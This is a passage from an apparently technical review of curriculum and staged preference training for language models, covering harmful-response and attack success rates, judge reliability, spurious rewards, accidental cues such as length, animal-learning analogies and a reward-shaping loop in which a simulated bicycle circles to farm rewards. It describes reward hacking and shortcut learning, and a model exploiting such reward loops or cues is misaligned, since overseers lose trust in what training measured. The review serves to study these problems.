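| Llama 3 8B, length-controlled | 18.2% | 24.9% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Mistral 7B, win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B, length-controlled | 15.1% | 27.1% | 5.1% | 3.9% |

With the new judge, Selective DPO still had a large advantage on Llama before the correction for length, but none after it. On Mistral, a gain of 16.4 points shrank to less than one. Part of the change may come from retraining Selective DPO. Retraining can't explain why ordinary DPO scored lower, with Mistral's length-controlled rate falling from 15.1% to 5.1%, because both papers took that baseline from SimPO. Gao and colleagues copied SimPO's published scores, while Pang and colleagues had the new judge score answers from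 its released models.

Results can also differ between benchmarks under the same judge. With Llama, MixDPO more than doubled ordinary DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but scored lower than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard (16.6% versus 20.4%). Pang and colleagues give standard errors of about one to two points for most of the Llama win rates on AlpacaEval 2. These errors reflect the limited number of test prompts, not how much the results would vary between training runs.

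The judge may also favour the same qualities as the ratings in the training data. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, and models from the same family judged many of the results. A higher score could therefore mean that the trained model has learned to write in a style that these models rate highly. That is a learned preference of a kind, but it is weak evidence of whether the model favours, for example, honesty over flattery.

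Even the harmlessness scores in Lin and colleagues' experiment measure relative harmlessness rather than overall safety. Llama's 93% means that GPT-4o usually judged the trained model's answer more harmless than the untrained model's, but both answers could still be harmful, or both could be safe.

These benchmarks also mostly test single answers to ordinary requests, without attacks or further training. A curriculum could improve every score without making the model any harder to talk out of its preferences.

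## Does ordering make safety training more robust

Kumar and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether a curriculum makes a learned preference harder to break. They took versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B without their original safety training, and taught them to prefer safe responses with about 7,400 preference pairs. They trained each model with all five methods, from Standard DPO to Staged-Competence, using three random seeds per method. They then gave the models harmful requests from three benchmarks, AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was harmful.

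On average, 23.5% of answers were harmful after Standard DPO and 9.9% after Staged-Competence. Five attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time after Standard DPO and 20.9% after Staged-Competence. Staged-Competence did better on every benchmark and under every attack with all three models, although the difference for one attack on Llama was within the noise between runs.

A test on familiar data would have missed most of this improvement. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the five methods were within about three points of one another in accuracy, meaning how often the model gave the safe response a higher probability. Curri-DPO was the most accurate on two of the three models, but it led to nearly twice as many harmful answers as Staged-Competence on the unfamiliar prompts.

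### How much comes from sorting

The table shows the average harmful response rate over the three benchmarks. The last column is the reduction from Standard DPO, in percentage points.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B | Mean | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% | – |
| Sequential | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% | 4.2 |
| Curri-DPO | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% | 4.5 |
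| Sqrt-Competence | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% | 9.6 |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% | 13.6 |

The Sequential method only sorts the pairs from easy to hard. Its mean is (16.5 + 34.5 + 7.0)/3 = 19.3%, so sorting lowers the rate from 23.5% to 19.3%. This 4.2-point drop is 31% of the full method's reduction. Kumar and colleagues give 9.7 points for Sqrt-Competence, probably because they averaged unrounded figures.

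The benefit of sorting looks real on two of the models. Llama's rate on AdvBench fell from 15.6% to 8.5%, with a standard deviation between seeds of at most 1 point. On Qwen, the improvement was smaller than the standard deviation between Standard DPO runs, which was 10.3 points on AdvBench.

Sorting may still help for reasons other than easy pairs preparing the model for hard ones. For example, if the learning rate falls during training, later pairs get smaller updates. The researchers did not run a hard-to-easy version for comparison. But Sequential might also understate the effect order can have. It makes five passes through the data, and if every pass starts again with the easy pairs, the model repeats a short easy-to-hard progression five times instead of going through one long one.

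On average, Sqrt-Competence appears to help more than twice as much as sorting, but this depends on Qwen, where the reduction was 19.4 points, compared with 3.9 on Llama and 5.6 on Yi. Without Qwen, the average reductions are practically the same for sorting (4.5 points), Curri-DPO (4.7) and Sqrt-Competence (4.8). Staged-Competence still does best, at 8.0 points.

The design also allows the competence schedule and the stages to be added separately. The schedule lowers the mean rate by 9.6 points without stages and by 9.1 with them. Stages and reference updates lower it by 4.5 points without the schedule and by 4.0 with it. Their effects therefore seem largely independent. But the schedule also uses easy pairs more often, and the stages also replace the reference model. The 9.4 points beyond the effect of sorting may include some further benefit of order, but the experiment can't separate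 it from these other changes.

The results were similar when the researchers tried two attacks on all five methods. Sorting lowered the attacks' success rates by averages of 4.5 and 4.9 points, and the full method lowered them by 22.6 and 15.0 points.

### Moving the model further

Kumar and colleagues tested whether safety training affects more than the first few tokens of a response. They calculated how much training had lowered the log-probability of each of the first 128 tokens in 200 unsafe responses. These measurements are especially useful because each reference update lets the model move further from its starting point.

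Staged-Competence lowered the total log-probability of the unsafe responses about three times as much as Standard DPO did. Between tokens 20 and 100, it lowered the log-probability by an average of 9.0 per token, compared with 3.3 for Standard DPO. A reduction of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 makes it about 8,100 times less likely.

The researchers describe this as deeper alignment, which could explain why the model resists an attack that gets past the start of its answer. But the advantage was no larger deep in the response. It was 2.7 times between tokens 20 and 100, compared with about three times overall. Training seems to have had a stronger effect at every position, which is what larger total movement would produce.

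All five methods used the same learning rate and β of 0.1, which rules out differences in tuning. But the staged methods keep replacing the reference model, so their models can still move farther from the original. Running ordinary DPO with a smaller β, or comparing models at equal distances from the original, would help show how much of the gain comes from this extra movement.

Even after moving this far, the models rarely refused harmless questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, they refused between 0% and 1.1% of the time after Staged-Competence and between 0% and 1.6% after Standard DPO. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were slightly lower after Staged-Competence than after Standard DPO, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama lost 3.2 points and the other two models gained slightly.

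### Rare harms, larger models and less data

Harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the benchmark prompts. In these categories, the harmful response rate fell from 29.7% with Standard DPO to 7.5% with Staged-Competence. In the other categories, it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%.

The curriculum reduced the harmful rate by about the same proportion in both groups, 75% in the rare categories and 73% in the others. Kumar and colleagues emphasize that the drop in percentage points was almost twice as large in the rare categories, at 22.2 versus 12.1, but those categories had more harmful answers to remove. The similar proportions are still a good result for generalization. Malware and cyberattacks, for example, made up only 2.1% of the training prompts, and the harmful rate there fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. The rate for unqualified professional advice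 remained high, at 18.7%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, with one seed each. Compared with Standard DPO, Staged-Competence lowered the harmful response rate by 1.6 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 points at 4 billion and 29 points at 8 billion. The rate with Staged-Competence stayed between 2% and 8%, so the gap widened because Standard DPO did worse on larger models. However, one developer had removed the safety training from the two smaller models and another had removed it from the largest, so the models differed in more than size.

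The researchers also trained Staged-Competence on random subsets of the pairs, again with one seed. These are the average harmful response rates on the three benchmarks:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, all pairs | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| Staged-Competence, 50% of pairs | 12.3% | 46.0% |
| Staged-Competence, 75% of pairs | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| Staged-Competence, all pairs | 11.4% | 4.0% |

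With 75% of the pairs, Staged-Competence beat Standard DPO on both models. The comparison didn't include Standard DPO on fewer pairs, so it doesn't show how much of the data either method needed. The 4.0% for Qwen is much lower than the 13.3% in the main experiment, which used a slightly smaller training set and three seeds. The single-seed results could therefore be several points off.

Results were less consistent on a larger dataset. The researchers built 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, a public collection of safe and unsafe responses, and ran each method once. Staged-Competence lowered Qwen's harmful response rate from 58.5% to 23.2%, but Llama's only from 72.2% to 65.6%. For Llama, the choice of data mattered far more than the curriculum. In the main experiment, which used fewer but cleaner pairs, its harmful response rate after standard DPO was about 22%.

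### The judge, the adapters and the starting models

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini both to filter the training data and to judge all the answers. If it misses some kind of harm, that harm could end up in the "safe" training responses and also go undetected in the tests.

To check the judge, GPT-4o-mini, two of the researchers labelled 200 answers without knowing which model or method had produced them. GPT-4o-mini agreed with their final labels 93% of the time, more often than three other judges. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it had labelled a harmful answer safe. Those 13 were among the 100 answers in the sample that it had labelled safe, an error rate of 13%, so the 9.9% in the main result is probably too low.

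Kumar and colleagues argue that these errors make the improvement look smaller than it is, because Standard DPO produces more harmful answers for the judge to miss. That is correct if the judge misses the same share of harmful answers from every method. But the check included only about 67 answers from each of three conditions (no safety training, Standard DPO and Staged-Competence), too few to rule out different miss rates.

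The researchers also trained only small LoRA adapters on two of the matrices in each attention layer. For Llama 3 8B, that is about 6.8 million parameters, less than 0.1% of the model. They acknowledge that training all the parameters might overwrite more of what the curriculum had taught. They did not test the finished models after further fine-tuning.

Most developers start with a model that already has some safety training. With the original versions of the three models, the average harmful response rate was about 2.1% after Standard DPO and 1.3% after Staged-Competence. The largest change was on SorryBench, where Llama's rate fell from 6.7% to 3.8%. These benchmarks left little room for improvement, and attacks, which would probably have left more, were not included in this comparison.

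### Experiments that changed the order of the stages

Staged-Competence has no version that shuffles the buckets, so the best evidence about the order of stages comes from other kinds of training. In the reward-model experiment by Lin and colleagues, shuffling the stages lowered both models' harmlessness scores by 7 points, though the experiment did not test the models against attacks.

The same experiment included a more gradual curriculum, which started with easy pairs and slowly mixed in hard ones. It scored 86% on harmlessness with both models, compared with 92% and 93% for the four-stage curriculum. The gradual version had no pairs of intermediate difficulty, so its lower score could come from the missing pairs rather than the lack of separate stages.

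*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) includes a comparison closer to the missing control, although it concerns users with different tastes rather than safety. Its method, CurriPO, uses reinforcement learning to adapt a model to a user whose preferences are hard to satisfy directly, by first training it in stages on other users' preferences. The researchers shuffled the order of the stages in each sequence but kept the number of stages and the amount of training in each the same. Every stage still started from the model produced by the previous one. The shuffled version did worse in every case.

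CurriPO is more like shaping than Staged-Competence is, because it chooses each stage according to what its current models can already do. It considers only users whose preferences those models already satisfy to some degree. When the researchers removed this limit, the method always targeted the user it was serving worst, and average satisfaction fell from 0.365 to 0.208. This resembles raising the standard too fast when training an animal. Safety training on a fixed dataset has no way to adjust the next step like this, so the result may not apply there.

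### Safety first or helpfulness first

Another kind of staged training teaches safety and helpfulness one after the other. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested both orders on models that carry out tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug but doesn't say how much. Before safety training, a Qwen model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. Afterwards, it asked the user for the dose.

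Plaut's training data came from 27 language models that each attempted 144 tasks. Two evaluator models scored every attempt from 0 to 3, separately for safety and for helpfulness. Each pair contained two attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2, which excluded hard pairs with small rating gaps. Plaut then used DPO to train four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on half the tasks, and tested them on the other half with three seeds. Each model was tested with the evaluator that had not labelled its training data.

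To measure how much safety survived later helpfulness training, Plaut calculated:

persistence = (S→H − H) / (S − H)

Here S, H and S→H are the safety scores after training on safety only, helpfulness only, and safety followed by helpfulness. A persistence of 1 means helpfulness training removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means it removed all of it.

The average was 0.84, and individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. The corresponding figure for helpfulness was 0.11 with a β of 0.05 and 0.04 with a β of 0.1, and neither was clearly different from zero. Training on safety second therefore erased nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness. Both orders produced models much closer to the safety-only model than to the helpfulness-only one, so the order mattered less than whether safety training was included.

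Forgetting alone can't explain why safety lasted and helpfulness didn't. Plaut suggests that safe behaviour may already be close to the best that small changes can achieve for helpfulness, which would give the second stage little to improve. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

In these runs, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 let the models move further but changed their behaviour only slightly more. If the same were true in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, a smaller β would not reproduce much of the staged method's gain. The tasks are very different, though, and three stages can loosen the limit on how far a model moves by more than a factor of two.

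Bhandari and colleagues found a similar imbalance in ordinary conversations. On HH-RLHF, helpfulness training reduced the average reward margin for harmlessness by 24% in a model that had already learned harmlessness, while harmlessness training reduced the margin for helpfulness by 69% in a model that had already learned helpfulness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness margin grew from 14.1 to 16.9 during later helpfulness training.

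*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* reports little difference between the two training orders for its own method. The average of the harmless rate and the helpful win rate was 86.25% with harmlessness first and 82.09% with helpfulness first, which the researchers call comparable. *OrthAlign*, a method that tries to keep later training from interfering with earlier training, averaged 79.59% and 77.27% in the same two orders. Its averages differ less than the two rates behind them because training on harmlessness last raised the harmless rate from 88.07% to 92.69% but lowered the helpful win rate from 71.12% to 61.87%.

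The order of data before preference training can also matter. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that saw the same safety text and web text in opposite orders near the end of pretraining. Later DPO weakened refusals less in the models that saw the safety text last. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety training started, but models that started earlier also saw more safety data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

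## Superstitious behaviour and accidental cues in preference data

The safety experiments counted harmful answers, but they could not show which features of a response the models had learned to favour. A preference pair records which response was preferred but not why, so a model can learn to favour something that merely accompanied the better response, such as its length. Animal psychologists have studied an extreme version of this problem, in which the reward does not depend on the animal's behaviour.

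### Skinner's pigeons

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner reduced pigeons to 75% of their well-fed weight and put them in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

Six of the eight birds developed habits so clear that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings. Another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and the last made brushing movements towards the floor. None of these habits had been noticeable before the feeding began.

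Skinner explained the habits by the accidental pairing of an action with food. If a bird happens to be turning when food arrives, it turns more often, and so is more likely to be turning when food next arrives. Short intervals should work best, because the bird does fewer other things between feedings. Skinner found that 15 seconds was much more effective than a minute.

The habits could last a long time without food. One bird, which hopped from side to side, made more than 10,000 hops after the feeding stopped. The hopping resumed when food returned. After Skinner extinguished it again and restarted the food, the bird began walking around the cage instead.

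If Skinner was right, early coincidences matter a great deal, because the first few rewards decide which habit later rewards will strengthen.

### Habits the birds already had

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure and recorded what four pigeons did in each second between feedings. The birds' behaviour just after food varied. Just before food, all four ended up pecking at the wall that held the food hopper, although one did so only after the feeding schedule changed.

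Accidental pairing does not easily explain how the pecking began. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the hopper opening, so food followed this behaviour most often. By Skinner's account, it should have grown stronger. Instead, it disappeared abruptly and pecking replaced it.

Timberlake and Lucas, in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), saw little pecking, but their birds also behaved alike. Nearly all of them stepped from side to side along the hopper wall, bumped it with their breasts and bobbed their heads. The researchers then tried to change this behaviour with real rewards:

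- They first trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles. Once food came regardless of behaviour, both habits declined quickly and the usual movements along the wall replaced them, much as natural behaviour displaces a trained response in instinctive drift.
- They extinguished the wall movements in four birds and then restarted the food. The same movements came back, rather than a new habit as in Skinner's bird.
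- They withheld food from four untrained birds whenever the birds stayed near the hopper. All four still developed the wall movements at first. Three later did less of this, but they switched to standing aside or circling, which other birds had done without any such training.

When Timberlake and Lucas moved the hopper to the middle of the floor, two of the four birds walked around it with their heads down, like pigeons looking for scattered seed. The researchers concluded that regular feeding brings out parts of a pigeon's natural search for food.

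Skinner was right that rewards given regardless of what the birds do produce regular patterns of behaviour, but his explanation of where those patterns come from is not well supported. Rewards that depended on behaviour changed the details of what the birds did, so accidental ones might too, but the birds mostly drew on behaviour they already had.

The closest parallel in language model training is found in some experiments where the reward is unrelated to the answer. Ordinary preference training is a looser parallel, because the labels reflect quality but also happen to favour features such as length. The mechanisms are different, so evidence about one is of little use for understanding the other.

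### Random rewards for language models

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models on mathematics problems with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Normally a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. In one version, they used a coin toss to decide each answer's reward instead.

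Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, and giving rewards at random raised it by 21.4. Rewarding only answers that matched a chosen wrong answer raised it by 24.1. Llama and OLMo models usually gained nothing from random rewards, and some got worse.

Random rewards seem to have strengthened Qwen's existing habit of writing out its reasoning as Python code, which it could not run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it did not. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Making Qwen start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points, because that model had no such useful habit.

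This resembles Timberlake and Lucas's finding that the outcome in pigeons depended on what the birds already tended to do. The resemblance does not explain why rewards assigned by coin toss would push a model in any direction, since GRPO's rewards and penalties cancel out on average.

Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping therefore favours what the model already does often. When they removed it, the gains became unreliable.

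Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same Qwen model, training often worked better without clipping, and clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They argued that stronger models gain more because fewer of their answers are wrong, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. A strong Llama model did improve in their experiments, but by their own formula, random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average, however strong the model is. The formula therefore explains the smoother training of strong models better than it explains their improvement.

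Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer test, the Qwen model reproduced none. They then trained it on freshly generated arithmetic, where only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise attributes gains from random rewards to memorized answers.

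Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated problems. They took two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more selective data. Both versions learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination:

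| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from identical training, so the difference must come from the model itself, whose earlier training determined how much a run could gain. Which run made a large gain was due to chance. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained less than half a point on average.

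In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics problems with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The prompt seems to bring out relevant behaviour, which random rewards can then strengthen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, still describes the cause of the gains as an open question.

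Random labels would have a different effect in DPO. Suppose a model favours one response with a scaled margin of 2, and the dataset contains that pair twice, once with each response marked as chosen. The label that agrees with the model has a weight of 0.119 and the one that disagrees has 0.881, so training pulls the margin back towards zero. Skinner's feedback loop occurs only when a learner's new habits affect which behaviour the next reward follows. GRPO has such a loop because the model keeps writing new answers, but DPO on a fixed dataset does not.

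### Cues that come with good answers

DPO is much more vulnerable to features that accompany good answers, such as length. The imbalance can be small. In the pairs that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are chosen more often in several preference datasets, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback can greatly amplify a slight imbalance.

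The choice of labels can change how much a model writes. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO on labels from GPT-4o with DPO on labels that simply marked the larger model's response as better. The GPT-4o labels led to answers about 200 characters longer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists cues besides length that preference models tend to overvalue, including bullet points, jargon and agreement with the user.

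In real data, a cue such as length is hard to separate from quality, because a longer answer may also be more complete. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) avoided this problem in *BA-DPO* by adding a cue unrelated to quality, a first name at the end of each UltraFeedback response. They then simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured certain groups of names. The average bias was about 1 in log-odds, so a typical annotator choosing between two equally good responses would pick the one with the favoured name about 73% of the time. Before DPO, the model signed with favoured and other names equally often. Afterwards, it gave favoured names a probability of 0.96.

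The DPO formula shows why training can exaggerate a bias. If the learned reward includes the annotators' bias, ideal training multiplies the odds of a favoured signature by exp(bias/β). With a bias of 1 and a β of 0.1, that is a factor of about 22,000. Real training stops long before this point, but its target is a far stronger preference for the signature than the labels show.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for DPO to pick up an accidental cue. The cue may predict the winner directly, as when chosen responses are longer on average, or it may vary together with a real difference in quality and get some of the credit. Both come from the makeup of the dataset, so more data of the same kind won't fix them.

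Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the cue. Each response in a pair is equally likely to be marked as chosen. Ties work like the random labels described above and pull the model's preference for the cue back towards zero. Ferrara and colleagues instead estimated the annotators' bias during training, which removed 81–95% of the shift in signatures. With real annotators, the method removed only about half of the length that DPO had added.

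Length becomes a shortcut when the model gives it too much weight, but removing the cue completely can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which weakening the link between length and reward more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer response.

### What a rat learns about a second signal

None of these experiments changed the order of the data. The classic evidence that order affects which cue an animal learns is blocking, an effect the psychologist Leon Kamin described in the late 1960s.

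Kamin's rats pressed a lever for food. Sometimes a signal came on and ended with a mild shock, and rats that had learned to expect the shock pressed less during the signal. Kamin measured this with a suppression ratio, which divides the number of presses during the signal by the total during the signal and an equally long period just before it. A ratio of 0.5 means the signal had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing completely.

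All the groups in the table later heard or saw the signals one at a time. The last column shows how they reacted to the light alone:

| First training | Second training | Ratio for the light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 trials with noise and light together | 0.05 |
| 16 trials with noise | 8 trials with noise and light together | 0.45 |
| 8 trials with noise and light together | 16 trials with noise | 0.25 |
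| 24 trials with noise | None | 0.44 |

Eight trials in which a noise and a light were paired with a shock were enough to make untrained rats fear the light. Rats that had already learned to fear the noise learned almost nothing about the light from the same trials, and reacted to it about as little as rats that had never seen it paired with a shock.

The second and third rows contain the same trials in opposite orders, so comparing them tests the effect of order. The rats that started with both signals learned more about the light. The true difference may be larger than the difference in the ratios, because these rats had more time to forget the light before the test.

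Kamin explained this by the absence of surprise, since the noise already predicted the shock and the light added no information. If the shock became stronger when the light first appeared, the rats did learn about the light. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a formula. Learning about each signal present is proportional to the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome that all the signals together predict.

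Blocking is less dependable than textbooks often suggest. In 2016, Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments with rodents that failed to reproduce it.

### How easy pairs could teach a shortcut

DPO contains something similar to the Rescorla–Wagner gap. A simplified model, based on the setting that Moya and colleagues analyse, shows how. Suppose responses differ only in accuracy and length, and write the scaled margin as:

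m = a × (difference in accuracy) + b × (difference in length)

The weights a and b start at zero and grow as the model learns to favour each feature. An update changes each weight in proportion to σ(−m) times the difference in that feature. Both updates share the factor σ(−m), so once one feature produces a large margin, learning slows for both.

For example, suppose early training has made length alone produce a margin of 4 whenever the chosen response is longer. The effect of a later pair depends on its lengths:

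- If the chosen response is again longer, the weight is 0.018, so the pair teaches accuracy about 28 times more slowly than it would have at the start. This is blocking.
- If the responses are equally long, the margin is 0 and the weight is 0.5. The pair teaches accuracy normally but does nothing to reduce the preference for length.
- If the chosen response is shorter, the margin is −4 and the weight is 0.982. The pair strongly corrects the preference for length.

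A curriculum can therefore leave a shortcut in place even when the hard pairs train the intended behaviour. Suppose the chosen response is one unit more accurate than the rejected one in every pair. It is also one unit longer in easy pairs, but the two responses are equally long in hard pairs. Training uses very small steps, and each stage ends when its pairs reach a margin of 4. Mixed training uses equal numbers of easy and hard pairs and stops when the hard pairs reach a margin of 4.

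| Order | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Margin for a short accurate answer over a long inaccurate one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, then hard | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Mixed | 4 | about 1.3 | about 0.7 |
| Hard, then easy | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In the last column, the inaccurate answer is 2.5 units longer. The model trained from easy to hard prefers that answer, although all three models do equally well on the hard training pairs. The easy pairs raised the weights on accuracy and length to 2 each, and the hard pairs then raised only the accuracy weight. The model trained in the opposite order had already learned accuracy when it reached the easy pairs, so it did not need to learn length.

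The example exaggerates the effect. Real stages usually last a set number of steps, so easy pairs at the end would still teach some preference for length. A neural network's features also change during training, and later stages can make it forget what it learned in earlier ones.

Replacing the reference model between stages would remove this blocking, because it resets every margin to 0. But pairs with longer chosen responses could then strengthen the preference for length again, and pairs with shorter chosen responses would correct it less.

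### Whether real easy pairs are like this

The prediction depends on what makes a pair easy. If easy pairs differ greatly in quality and only slightly in length, starting with them should help a model learn to attend to quality, as it may have helped Lawrence's rats attend to brightness. Starting with easy pairs could mislead the model if irrelevant differences are larger, relative to differences in quality, in the easy pairs than in the hard ones. Developers could check this before training by comparing response lengths and formatting across difficulty levels.

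Sorting by held-out loss seems particularly risky because the pairs that a model can predict most easily come first, whatever feature makes them predictable. In the easiest pairs that Gao and colleagues found, for example, a model could reject the childish babble by learning to avoid a gushing style, without learning anything about accuracy.

Rating gaps have a different weakness. If the judge likes long answers, some pairs will have a large gap mainly because one response is longer.

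Research outside preference training supports part of the argument. In 2021, Pezeshki and colleagues described "gradient starvation", in which a network reduces its loss using one set of features and then has too little gradient left to learn other useful ones. This can happen even when the data is randomly ordered, so a shortcut doesn't need a curriculum to gain an advantage.

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tracked shortcuts as reward models trained. They changed the surface of a response while keeping its meaning, and measured how much the reward model's margin changed. They then gave less weight to examples that showed strong reliance on the surface. Similar measurements after each stage of a curriculum could show whether the easy pairs create a shortcut and whether the hard pairs remove it. The curriculum experiments described earlier did not track a known shortcut like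 this, so they did not test the prediction.

### An experiment that would test it

A direct test could combine the planted signatures of Ferrara and colleagues with the controls that curriculum experiments need:

1. Sort a preference dataset by difficulty and end every response with one of two invented names. In easy pairs, give one name to the chosen response 90% of the time and the other name to the rejected response. In hard pairs, give both responses the same name.
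2. Train models from easy to hard, from hard to easy and on a full mixture. Add the random-stage control from *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).
3. Show every pair equally often, keep the learning rate constant and keep the original reference model. Use enough random seeds to measure the noise between runs.
4. After each stage, compare the model's probabilities for two copies of a response that differ only in the name. Also let the model write new answers and count the names it uses.
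5. Repeat the experiment with the biased names in the hard pairs instead of the easy ones, to separate the effect of when the cue appears from the effect of difficulty.

The shortcut hypothesis predicts the strongest preference for the name after easy-to-hard training and the weakest after hard-to-easy training. Forgetting would produce the opposite pattern, because the biased pairs come last in the hard-to-easy run. Forgetting is a serious possibility because, in the experiments on mathematics and answer formats in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, models usually followed the convention they were trained on last. If the two effects are about equally strong, they could cancel out in the final model, so the measurements after each stage are needed to detect them.

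Another version could give the favoured name to the chosen response in half the hard pairs and to the rejected response in the other half. The shortcut would then favour the wrong response in half the hard pairs, so comparing the two versions would show whether later data must contradict a cue to stop the model from relying on it.

Names are an artificial cue, so the researchers should also test length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) gives a reward model a short correct answer, a long correct answer and an incorrect answer to the same mathematics question. Researchers could use the same answers with DPO to see whether a model's preference for length ever outweighs correctness. They should also measure formatting, because *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that reducing reliance on one cue can increase reliance on another.

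## When the intermediate step becomes the goal

Shaping carries a different risk from accidental cues in preference data, because the trainer deliberately rewards behaviour that the final standard would reject. Skinner, for example, fed his pigeon just for turning towards the spot he eventually wanted it to peck. The intermediate behaviour usually disappears once the trainer stops rewarding it. It can persist if the reward continues, or if the learner picks up a broader habit from it than the trainer intended.

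### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal. A rider that can barely balance will seldom reach a distant goal by chance, so rewarding progress along the way seems natural. In their first experiments, they rewarded driving towards the goal but did not penalize driving away from it.

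The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it earned rewards while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading back. The learning algorithm worked properly, but the reward favoured the wrong behaviour.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a simplified version. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal adds 100. If every move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, then one move forward and one back add 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point. The bicycle can repeat this forever and eventually score more than it would by reaching the goal.

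### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without creating such loops. The designer gives every state, meaning every situation the learner can be in, a number Φ called its potential. States closer to the goal usually get a higher potential. Each move then earns:

bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

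The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. If γ is 1, delay makes no difference.

Suppose γ is 1 and the bicycle goes round a loop of three states with potentials of 0, 1 and 2:

| Move | Bonus from the formula | Bonus for progress only |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| From 2 back to 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Whole lap | 0 | 2 |

Going round the loop no longer gives a net bonus. The same is true with a γ of 0.9, where the three bonuses are 0.9, 0.8 and −2. Discounting the second and third for delay gives a total of 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62 = 0.

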